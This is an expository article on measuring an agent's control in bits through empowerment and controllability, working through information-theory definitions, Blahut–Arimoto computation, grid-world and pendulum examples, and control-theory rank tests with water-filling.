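# Empowerment and controllability: measuring in bits how far an agent can steer its outcomes

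## Measuring control as information

An agent controls an outcome to the extent that its choices determine which outcome occurs. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and artificial life measure this control in bits, using information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 to describe how much of a message gets through a noisy line. They treat the agent's choice as the message sent, the world as the line, and the outcome as the message received. Control is zero bits if the choice makes no difference, and it grows with the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) called one such measure empowerment. Later papers define several related measures, for choices that range from a single action to the weights of a neural network.

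### Agents, parameters and returns

Most of this research uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by collecting rewards. A thermostat can illustrate them. The state is the situation at one moment, here the room's temperature and the hour. The actions are what the agent can do, here turning the heater on or off. After each action the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, because the weather changes and people open windows. A Markov decision process fully describes such a problem by specifying the states, the actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a, the probabilities of the starting states, and a reward r(s,a), which is a number for each step. The thermostat's reward might be one point for every comfortable hour, minus the price of the fuel.

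A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and its parameters are the numbers that determine how the agent responds to each state. "Turn the heater on whenever the room is colder than θ degrees" is a policy with one parameter, the set point θ. A neural network that steers a robot is a policy with thousands of parameters or more. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a winter's day, and the return R is the total reward in that episode.

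Now let somebody turn the dial to a random position every morning, before the day begins. The distribution of those positions is a prior over the parameters, written p(θ), and the capital letter Θ stands for the parameters as a random quantity. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, use this arrangement with random neural networks in place of dial positions. For given parameters, the probability of a whole run of states and actions is a product:

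p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁,θ) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂,θ) × p(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

The parameters θ appear only in the π factors, which are the policy's probabilities for each action. The other factors describe the environment. Summing the product over all runs with return r gives p(r|θ), the probability that an agent with parameters θ collects r. This distribution and the prior determine how much control the parameters give over the return.

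### Entropy and mutual information

A light switch makes the arithmetic easier. Let X be the position of the switch and Y the state of the lamp a second later. Entropy measures the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A lamp that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that is on 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, and one that is always on has none. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits. Some authors use natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms and measure entropy in nats; one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

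Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose the user sets the switch to "on" and "off" equally often. If the lamp always follows the switch, no uncertainty about the lamp remains. If it follows the switch 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, 0.469 bits remain. If it flickers at random regardless of the switch, the whole bit remains.

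Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The three switches score 1 bit, 0.531 bits and 0 bits. The second switch works nine times in ten but scores only 0.531 because nothing signals a failure, so a lit lamp always leaves some doubt about the switch's position. A switch that failed equally often but showed a red fault light instead of either result would score 0.9 bits. A switch with its wires crossed, so that the lamp always does the opposite, scores a full bit because the formula doesn't take into account which result the user wanted.

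The formula measures control as the variety of the outcomes minus their unpredictability once the choice is made. Control therefore needs both variety and predictability. A lamp with a burnt-out bulb is perfectly predictable but gives no control, because only one outcome ever occurs. The flickering lamp has the most variety a lamp can have, but it gives no control either, because its outcomes are just as unpredictable after the choice is made. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) tests a similar case with a simulated system that keeps changing state while the agent has only one action available. The computed control is 0 bits over one, two and three steps. An agent with many actions also has no control if they all produce the same outcome, as in Klyubin and colleagues' example of an agent with a hundred actions and a single perceived result. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*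 (2026) gives the value for perfect control over N equally likely, distinguishable states as log₂ N bits.

The same subtraction gives the mutual information between a policy's parameters and its return, I(R;Θ), which Furuta and colleagues call policy information capacity (PIC). PIC is high when returns differ widely between parameter settings but little between episodes with the same setting.

### How much flows and how much could flow

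All these cases share one scheme. The agent, or an experimenter acting for it, chooses an input x, which may be a sequence of actions, a set of policy parameters, or a skill, meaning a label that selects one of several learned behaviours. The outcome y may be a later state, a sensor reading, the return, or whether the agent succeeded. The environment acts as a noisy channel between the two. A channel in Shannon's sense is the table of probabilities p(y|x), the chance of each outcome for each input.

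Mutual information depends on the channel and also on how often each input occurs. A user who sets the switch to "on" nine times in ten gets less information through it than one who uses both positions equally, and a user who never touches it gets none. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest value that any distribution over the inputs can reach:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

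For the switches, equal use of both positions is the best distribution. In bits:

| Behaviour of the lamp | Equal use | "On" nine times in ten | Always "on" | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the switch | 1 | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows it 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Flickers at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we measure control from an agent's actual behaviour, we cannot distinguish a fixed habit from powerlessness, as the column of zeros for the user who always chooses "on" shows. To avoid this, we can compute the capacity, which does not depend on the agent's habits, or fix a distribution over inputs in advance.

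A thermostat shows how far the mutual information under a given prior can fall below the capacity. Its dial has four positions, 16, 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the outcome is the room's temperature at eight on a winter evening. With a strong heater, each position produces its own temperature, and a prior that makes the four positions equally likely yields 2 bits. With a weak heater that cannot warm the room beyond 18 degrees, the upper three positions all produce 18. Under the same prior, the evening temperature is then 16 on a quarter of the days and 18 on the rest, and the mutual information drops to 0.811 bits. With the same weak heater, a prior that puts the dial at 16 on half of the days reaches the capacity, 1 bit, while a prior that covers only 20 and 22 yields 0 bits. Different weights in a neural network can also produce the same behaviour, so a figure for a network means little without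 its prior.

From here on, *controllability* means I(Θ;Y), the mutual information between policy parameters and outcome under a stated, fixed prior. *Empowerment* means the capacity of the channel from the agent's choices to its outcomes. Controllability is at most the capacity of the channel from the same parameters to the same outcome, and can be much lower.

Empowerment is usually measured for a particular state, since the channel changes with the agent's situation. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The lever has no effect on the light at one end of the corridor and controls it fully at the other, and the probability that it works rises steadily in between. When the lever does not work, a coin flip sets the light. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lever has an "on" and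 an "off" position. In the middle room, the lever works half the time and the light matches it 75% of the time, so the capacity is 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of the 1 bit in the room with full control.

Such fractions of a bit have an exact meaning only over many uses of the channel. A single press of the 90% switch either works or fails. Over a thousand presses, a user with a well-designed pattern of presses can transmit up to about 531 bits with very few errors, by Shannon's coding theorem. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise ties empowerment's operational meaning to repeated use. The paper also uses the maximising input distribution only to score a state, without suggesting that a person in that state would behave that way. For an agent that acts only once, empowerment is therefore better suited to comparing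 situations than to predicting success.

### Other uses of the two words

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Furuta and colleagues write that raising PIC means raising "reward controllability", but in a footnote they suggest that PIC and its companion POIC, which replaces the return with whether an episode counts as optimal, might be regarded as a type of empowerment. Both measures use a fixed prior over the parameters, so under the definitions above they are controllabilities, and the word "capacity" in their names is misleading.

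*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes empowerment as a measure of controllability in bits and separates two versions that other authors sometimes conflate. Potential empowerment is the most control that a state allows. Effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of skills achieves from that state, and its definition involves no maximisation. In the paper's example of a hiker on a mountain, maximising potential empowerment leads to the summit, where many trails begin, while maximising effective empowerment leads down the different trails. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's earlier work. Abel and colleagues define empowerment as a maximum over a set of possible agents, and still use the term when the set has only one member and there is nothing to maximise.

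"Controllability" also has other senses. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) uses it for the influence of actions on outcomes, which is one ingredient of empowerment alongside the variety of outcomes the agent can achieve. In control engineering, it is traditionally a yes-or-no property. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call a system controllable from a given state if, for every final state, some control input can take the system there. A heater that reaches each temperature on its dial only occasionally, by luck, could meet this definition and still score close to zero bits.

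### When information amounts to influence

Mutual information is symmetric, so the switch and the lamp carry equal information about each other. A positive value shows that two things vary together, but not whether one influences the other. In *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023) give the example of an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. Advertising raises sales, and so does warm weather, which also leads more people to wear shorts. In their model, the number of people in shorts carries 0.56 bits about sales and advertising carries 0.41, so an owner relying on mutual information alone would try to change what people wear. Simoes and colleagues then compute how much the uncertainty about sales falls when someone sets each quantity directly, regardless of the weather. By this measure, shorts give 0 bits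 and advertising still gives 0.41.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) models the outcome as Y = f(X, U), where f is a fixed function and U stands for all the chance disturbances. If U is independent of X, the mutual information I(X;Y) measures the causal influence of X on Y. Without that independence, the error can be as large as the maximum possible mutual information. In Ay's example, the outcome exactly copies one two-valued input and does not depend on a second. As the two inputs become perfectly correlated, the mutual information between the second input and the outcome rises to a full bit.

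To compute empowerment from recorded data, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore require in *Empowerment* that the input and outcome have no common cause and that the outcome does not influence the input. These requirements still apply when we maximize over inputs. If we treated a table of the shop's sales against the number of people in shorts as a channel, its capacity would be at least 0.56 bits. The probabilities p(y|x) have to describe what happens when somebody sets x, which may differ from what was recorded alongside x.

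When an agent reacts to what it observes, its actions can carry information about things it does not control. A thermostat turns the heater on when the weather is cold, so someone could use a log of its actions to predict frost on the car outside, which the thermostat does not affect. This problem does not arise with an open-loop sequence of actions, which the agent selects beforehand and carries out without observing anything along the way. For agents that do observe as they act, Capdepuy replaced mutual information with directed information. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes this as a sum over time steps of the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already gave. A simpler solution is to measure how much information the outcome carries about the policy parameters θ. If a random number generator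 draws θ before the episode begins, nothing in the episode can affect the draw, so any such information must come through the agent's behaviour, even though each action was a response to the state.

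## An agent in a maze: empowerment from actions to sensor readings

The oldest of these measures needs neither rewards nor policy parameters. Klyubin and colleagues took a sequence of n actions as the agent's choice, and whatever its sensor reads just after the last action as the outcome Y. They defined n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel between the two:

E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Y)

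The sequence is open-loop, and only the final reading counts. Feedback along the way can raise the figure.

### A utility function without a task

Designers of adaptive systems usually have to write a new utility function, a score that ranks situations, for each task. Living things use a more general approach, keeping variables such as temperature or blood sugar within limits, but the variables differ between species. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that they could compute the same way for any body, looking only at the near future. They noticed that nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person. Players of the board game Othello already used a similar idea called mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

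Channel capacity measures empowerment better than a count of actions does, because it accounts for actions that share a result and for actions that have several possible results. The resulting rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Salge and colleagues illustrate it with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They also point out that the rule is limited, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that lies in a state with few options. The proposal also includes a biological hypothesis, that evolution produces creatures which behave as if they maximised empowerment. Salge and colleagues say that no work so far settles it.

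Klyubin and colleagues counted only the differences that the agent itself can perceive, so the outcome is a sensor reading. A second paper by the same three researchers, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, and different results if the feeling in the hands counts too. A neurosurgeon might also notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this difference doesn't count if the patient never perceives any effect of it.

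### Boxes and a maze

Their first experiment used an infinite grid of square cells. The agent could move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor measured its exact position. After n steps it could be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, and its empowerment was the logarithm of that number. For five steps this gives 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, from every starting point.

Klyubin and colleagues then placed a box in one cell and computed five-step empowerment around it, in four versions:

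| | Box cannot move | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports the agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Sensor also reports the box's position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks some paths, so cells near it score slightly lower. Adding the box's position to the sensor doesn't change these scores, since the agent cannot move the box. A movable box blocks no paths, so an agent that cannot sense it scores the same everywhere. When the sensor includes the box's position, cells close to the box score highest, because two routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. The highest score, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. The agent's physical abilities are the same in both rows of the right-hand column, so the difference of up to 1.86 bits comes entirely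 from the sensor.

The second experiment put the agent in a ten-by-ten maze with walls between some cells. The sensor again reported the agent's position. The table gives the lowest and highest empowerment values that Klyubin and colleagues found in the maze, with the number of reachable cells for each.

| Horizon | Empowerment in bits | Reachable cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
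| 2 steps | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

Empowerment is low in dead ends and high in well-connected places. Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average walking distance to all the other cells, and found that cells with high empowerment tend to have short average distances. This is a little surprising, since the average distance depends on the whole maze and empowerment only on what lies within ten steps. Adding a predator to the maze would leave the average distances unchanged but lower empowerment near the predator, assuming that all actions of a dead agent have the same effect.

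### Counting reachable readings

The logarithms in these experiments follow from the definition of empowerment. In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, so H(Y|A) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(Y). If the agent can reach N distinguishable readings, H(Y) is at most log₂ N, and it reaches that maximum when all N are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reading and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Empowerment is therefore log₂ N. Salge and colleagues give this proof, and Ji and colleagues restate it as a lemma about reachable states.

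A three-by-three grid is small enough to work through by hand. The agent has the same five actions, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is.

| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
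| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 8 cells, 3.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

Now suppose the sensor reports only the column. In one step, the agent can produce three readings from either the centre or the middle of the top side, so both positions have an empowerment of 1.58 bits. The middle of the left side drops to 1 bit, the same as the corners.

The input distribution matters even here. Of the 25 two-step sequences from the centre, five end in the centre, three in each side cell and two in each corner. An agent that picked sequences with equal probability would end up in the centre too often, and the mutual information would be 3.10 bits instead of 3.17.

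### Why the maximum matters

That gap is small, but it can be much larger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, it reaches the second state once in a hundred times. The mutual information is then −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.056 nats, which is close to the zero of an agent with no control. The capacity is ln 2, about 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit. The agent reaches it by choosing the last action half the time and any of the other 99 the rest of the time. The number of duplicate actions doesn't affect the capacity, which depends on the two states the agent can reach.

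Duplicates become common as sequences grow longer. Jung and colleagues show this with a system of three states and two actions, in which the third state is a trap the agent cannot leave. They report the exponential of the information in nats, which is an effective number of options. In the second state the two actions have different results, so the agent has two options at one step. If it chooses sequences uniformly, this number falls to 1.75 at two steps and 1.14 at five, because most of the 32 five-step sequences end in the trap. The maximised value stays at 2. Under a uniform distribution, the agent would therefore appear to lose control as the horizon grows, even though at every horizon it can choose a sequence that avoids the trap.

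### Computing the maximum under noise

When actions have uncertain results, counting no longer works and the maximum has to come from a numerical search. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It needs the table p(y|a), the probability of each reading y for each action or action sequence a, and proceeds as follows:

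1. Give every action the same probability p(a).
2. Compute how often each reading would occur: q(y) = Σ p(a) p(y|a), summed over the actions.
3. For each action, compute how far its readings differ from that average: d(a) = Σ p(y|a) log₂ [p(y|a) / q(y)], summed over the readings.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then divide all the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
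5. Repeat from step 2. The current estimate of the capacity is Σ p(a) d(a); stop when it barely changes.

Probability shifts from actions whose results resemble the average to actions with more distinctive results. Salge and colleagues note that any starting distribution works if it gives every action a nonzero probability, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied.

Consider an agent on a slippery floor with two actions. "Stay" always leaves it in cell 1. "Step" takes it to cell 2 half of the time, and otherwise it slips and remains in cell 1. With equal probabilities, it ends in cell 1 three times in four. The first iteration then runs:

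| | Stay | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| d(a), in bits | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| 2 to the power d(a) | 1.333 | 1.155 |
| Product with the starting probability | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| New probability | 0.536 | 0.464 |

The estimate rises from 0.311 bits to 0.317. Further iterations approach the capacity, 0.322 bits, at which the agent stays with probability 0.6 and steps with probability 0.4. The two values of d are equal there, so shifting more probability would not raise the estimate. In the example with 100 actions, the algorithm reaches the capacity in a single iteration, because the multiplier is 100 for the rare action and 1/0.99 for each of the others, which gives the two results equal probability.

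Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a standard test problem, a taxi on a five-by-five grid, with noise that sends a fifth of its moves in a random direction. The taxi can also pick up or drop off a passenger, but only at the right places. Empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or about 5 to 16 effective options. Central cells scored high and corners low, as in the maze. Empowerment was also higher in the cell where a passenger was waiting and in cells up to two steps away, from which the taxi could reach and pick up the passenger within three actions. Passengers affect the values because the state, which serves as the sensor reading here, includes the passenger's location, even though nothing in the program marked passengers as important.

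### What an agent that seeks empowerment does

Blahut–Arimoto returns the capacity and a distribution over action sequences. The 2005 paper describes this distribution as the way to act for an agent trying to get the most information into its sensor. Salge and colleagues stress that the actions of an agent trying to be in a highly empowered state follow a different distribution.

An agent that starts in the best cell and draws a five-step action sequence from the maximising distribution would be equally likely to end in any of 46 cells. An agent that seeks empowerment instead computes the empowerment of each cell it can enter next and moves to the one with the highest value. It stays put once no neighbouring cell has higher empowerment. Because this rule is greedy, the agent can stop at a local maximum even when there are better cells elsewhere in the maze.

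Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, applied the same rule to a pole hinged on a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. The outcome was the pole's angle after ten pushes, sorted into 101 bins. At every step the controller chose the push that led to the more empowered state, and the pole stayed upright, although nothing in the set-up made balancing a goal. From the upright position the agent can still let the pole fall to either side. Beyond a critical angle the pole falls whatever the agent does, so empowerment is zero. Empowerment was highest, by a margin of 0.07 bits, when the pole leaned slightly and was swinging back towards the vertical. The agent could not reach those states by its own pushes, so it kept the pole balanced instead.

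### The cost of a long horizon

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, which soon makes exact computation impossible, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and 9.8 million of ten. In a deterministic grid, one can avoid enumerating them by keeping a list of the cells reached so far, but in general there is no such shortcut for noisy systems. In the version of the algorithm that Jung and colleagues used for continuous states, the work per iteration grows with the square of the number of sequences, so with five actions, looking one step further takes 25 times as much work. They typically looked only three or five steps ahead.

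Salge and colleagues describe an approximation by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, called impoverished empowerment, that needs less computation. It considers all short action sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and repeats this from where they end. A little noise helps because it favours sequences whose end points lie far apart. Without noise, two neighbouring cells count for as much as two distant ones. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, the same three researchers later proposed a "soft-horizon" version for programs that play Sokoban and Pac-Man without an explicit goal.

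### Are the horizon and the sensor arbitrary?

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose the number of steps, n. At one step, an agent locked in a closet with walls one cell away scores as high as an agent in an open field. At 100 steps, the agent in the ten-by-ten maze can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. In the three-by-three grid, empowerment is already the same everywhere at four steps. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

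*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) makes the charge of arbitrariness directly. Its counterexample is a state whose empowerment depends on whether the horizon n is even or odd, so the value never settles as n grows. A hall with two side rooms is an example. From the hall, the agent must choose one of the rooms, and every action in a room leads back to the hall. In the hall, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment at one step, 0 at two steps, 1 at three, and so on. In a room, the values for the same horizons are 0, 1, 0. Whether the hall or a room gives more control therefore depends only on whether n is even or odd. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) contains a similar construction, in which a longer horizon only shifts the phase of the alternation.

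This objection is sound for the n-step measure, but it depends on counting only the final reading. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* suggests that the capacity from actions to whole trajectories might fix the problem, although it prefers a measure based on the reward an optimal agent could obtain. The second 2005 paper had already allowed the outcome to be the full sequence of readings, which gives both the hall and the rooms a score of 2 bits over four steps. Using the full sequence also makes the map less flat. On the three-by-three grid, the centre and a corner both scored 3.17 bits when only the final position counted. If the agent records its position after each of four steps, it can produce 313 different records from the centre and 157 from a corner, which gives 8.29 and 7.29 bits. But recording more does not always help. Salge and colleagues observe that if the sensor stored every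 action the agent had taken, all action sequences would be distinguishable from any starting cell, and the map would be flat again.

Another repair keeps the final reading but combines many horizons. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) defines discounted empowerment as a sum of the capacities at successive horizons, with a factor λ that gives longer horizons less weight. For any λ below 1, the hall ranks above the rooms. In the small grid, horizons of four steps or more add the same amount to every cell, so the differences between cells come from the shorter horizons. This method avoids choosing a single n but requires choosing λ, which sets how much the distant future counts.

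In their second 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to design a sensor for an agent near a signal source, with four-step empowerment as the measure of fitness. The sensor could compare the signal at up to 20 points. Close to the source, evolution produced clusters of points that registered the agent's location and gave an empowerment of 4.32 bits, the most that 20 readings allow. At 20 cells from the source, it produced arcs of points that registered only the source's direction and gave 3.25 bits. In the reverse experiment, the sensor had 16 fixed readings and evolution chose up to ten possible jumps for the agent. Many different sets of jumps did equally well, reaching the maximum of 4 bits near the source and 2.81 bits at 20 cells. When the agent could jump farther, it reached 4 bits everywhere they tested.

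The estimate also depends on how finely the actions and sensor readings are divided. In the 2008 paper, a robot dog tilted its head at random while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. Klyubin and colleagues divided the tilts and the readings into between 2 and 15 bins each. Depending on the number of bins, the same 1,000 actions gave between 0.52 and 2.03 bits. Part of this spread may be an artefact, because fine bins hold few observations each, and Salge and colleagues warn that thinly filled bins can produce spurious mutual information.

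Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the "main free variable" of their model. They argue that once the sensors, actions, resolution and horizon are settled, the calculation is the same for a maze, a pole or a robot dog. Empowerment therefore doesn't need a new formula for each task, but someone still has to choose the settings. The body of an animal or a robot narrows the choice because it comes with particular sensors and muscles. For a simulated agent, the designer decides. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats this freedom as an advantage and defines the sensor as the part of the state that the agent seeks to control. Salge and colleagues likewise suggest giving an agent a location sensor if it should concentrate on moving around. Both uses are sensible, but they bring back some of the task-specific design that empowerment was meant to avoid.

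Jung and colleagues argue that a short horizon is enough where the dynamics are smooth, as with a pole, because the advantage of the best states is already noticeable from some distance. A short horizon fails where new options appear abruptly and are too far away to reach within it, as can happen with the taxi's passenger or the pushable box. For example, an agent six cells away from the box has the same five-step empowerment as an agent in an empty world.

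## A machine under noise: controllability in control theory and the effect of feedback

In a maze, an agent can reach a finite number of cells, so we can measure its control by counting them. This doesn't work for a cart or a pendulum, which moves through a continuum of positions. Control engineers instead ask whether the controls can take such a machine from any state to any other.

### The rank test

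For a linear machine, a calculation called the rank test answers this question with yes or no. A machine is linear if its next state follows from its current state and controls by fixed multiplications and additions:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

Here x lists the state variables and u the controls. The matrix A describes how the machine moves by itself, and B describes what the controls do to it.

The state of a cart on a rail consists of its position and speed. In each time step the cart moves by its current speed, and its motor adds u to the speed. If the cart starts at rest at position zero, its state after two steps is AB u₀ + B u₁. The column B is (0, 1), because the latest push has changed only the speed. The column AB is (1, 1), because the earlier push has had time to change the position too. The two columns point in different directions, so the two pushes can produce any combination of position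 and speed. For example, a push of 1 followed by a push of −1 moves the cart one unit along the rail and stops it there.

The general test puts the columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side, where n is the number of state variables. The machine is controllable if the rank, which is the number of independent directions these columns span, equals n. The cart has two state variables and rank 2, so it passes. If we put a second cart on the rail and the motor cannot move it, n rises to 4 while the rank stays at 2, so the two-cart system fails the test.

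The test assumes that the pushes can be as large as necessary and that nothing disturbs them. The cart would still pass with a motor a thousand times weaker, although any vibration of the rail might then hide the motor's effect.

### Limited power and noise

A graded measure has to include both the vibration and the limit on the motor. We can write the outcome as

y = F u + z

where u now lists all the pushes in a sequence, F contains the effect of each push on the final state, and z is Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The agent may choose any distribution for u whose average squared size is at most P, the power. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel. Blahut–Arimoto is unnecessary here, since the maximum has a formula.

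The singular value decomposition of F splits the machine into separate directions. A push along one input direction moves the outcome only along one output direction, multiplied by a gain. For example, a table might have a strong motor for left and right and a weak one for forwards and back. One unit of input moves it 2 cm in the strong direction or 0.5 cm in the weak one, and vibration adds an error with a variance of 1 in each. Both gains are nonzero, so both directions pass the rank test.

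For one direction with gain g, suppose the pushes have a Gaussian distribution with variance p. No other distribution with that variance does better, because the Gaussian gives the outcome the highest possible entropy. A Gaussian quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe v) nats. The outcome has variance g²p + 1 if we don't know the push, and variance 1 if we do. Subtracting the two entropies gives

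I = ½ ln(1 + g²p)

With several directions, the terms add up and the agent has to divide the power P between them. Adding power to a direction that already has power p raises its information at a rate of ½ / (p + 1/g²), so any extra power should go where p + 1/g² is lowest. This is called water-filling because it works like pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor under each direction is at height 1/g², and the depth of the water above it is the power that direction receives.

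For the table, the floors are 0.25 and 4. The first 3.75 units of power all go to the strong direction, which raises its level to 4, and the two directions share any further power equally. At a power of 10, the water level is (10 + 0.25 + 4) / 2 = 7.125, which leaves 6.875 for the strong direction and 3.125 for the weak one.

| Power | Strong direction | Weak direction | Capacity | Information with an even split |
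|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 nats | 0.61 nats |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.39 nats | 1.26 nats |
| 10 | 6.875 | 3.125 | 1.96 nats | 1.93 nats |

At a power of 1, the weak direction adds nothing to the capacity, even though it counts fully toward the rank. The difference between rank and capacity is clearer for the cart. Its two gains over two steps are 1.62 and 0.62, and with unit power and noise its capacity is 0.64 nats. If the motor is a thousand times weaker, the rank is still 2, but the capacity falls to about a millionth of a nat.

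When power is high, the rank determines how fast capacity grows with power, though not how much capacity there is at any given power. Each time the power quadruples, every direction in use gains almost exactly one bit, so a machine of rank 2 gains two bits and a machine of rank 5 gains five.

Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as a generalisation of controllability and observability together. A system is observable if its sensor readings are enough to work out its state. If the table's sensor reported only its position forwards and back, the capacity at a power of 1 would drop from 0.80 nats to 0.11, even though the motors would be as strong as before.

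Without noise, the agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a push, and the capacity would be infinite. Jung and colleagues' agents choose from a finite list of actions, but in a noiseless continuous world each action usually leads to a slightly different point, so every state gets the same maximum score. They therefore add a little artificial noise, which they interpret as the limited precision of motors or sensors. The designer thus chooses both the noise and the power, and the result depends on their ratio. Halving the typical size of the noise has the same effect as quadrupling the power.

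Noise can also come from other agents. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats each agent's actions as noise in the other agents' channels. The agents take turns applying water-filling to their own channels until none can improve by changing only its own distribution. In an experiment with two pendulums connected by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment, one dominated the other when their strengths were unequal, and they cooperated when their strengths were similar.

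### Pendulums and other nonlinear machines

A pendulum isn't linear, because the effect of a push depends on where the pendulum is and how fast it moves. We usually approximate it by a linear machine around its current state. To do this, we simulate what the pendulum would do with no control, and compute how much a small push at each step would change the final state. These sensitivities form the matrix F, and water-filling then works as before.

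Suppose a pendulum consists of a weight on a light rod one metre long, and the agent gives it a small knock at the start. Gravity amplifies the deviation if the pendulum is upright and pulls it back if it hangs down. Measured in units of the angle that the knock would add in 0.32 seconds without gravity, the change after 0.64 seconds is 3.63 in the upright position and 0.91 in the hanging one. With knocks as large as the noise, the formula gives 1.33 nats for the upright pendulum and 0.30 for the hanging one. Both positions pass the rank test when a motor can turn the pivot, but the graded measure is higher for the upright position because the same small effort has a larger effect there.

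The approximation holds only for small pushes. A weak motor may be able to swing a hanging pendulum to the top by pushing in rhythm, but a calculation that assumes the pendulum stays close to hanging motionless doesn't account for this.

It also leaves open what the agent should do. The classical controller estimates how much control a state offers using a distribution of imagined pushes, centred on zero. It never executes these pushes, but computes the direction in which empowerment rises and moves the machine that way. The estimate already uses derivatives of the machine's motion, so finding this direction requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation and are often unstable.

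Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, merged probing and acting. They centred the imagined pushes on a planned sequence of controls instead of on zero, so that the capacity depends on the plan. Their controller works as follows:

1. Generate many variations of the current plan.
2. Simulate each one and compute the capacity around its path, by linearisation and water-filling.
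3. Add the score for the task, if there is one, and update the plan towards the better variations.
4. Execute the first control of the plan, move the rest forward by one step, and repeat.

Only first derivatives are needed. The merger is not quite complete, because the controller executes only the centre of the distribution. The spread around that centre, which determines the capacity, remains hypothetical. Empowerment also becomes a property of a planned path rather than of a state.

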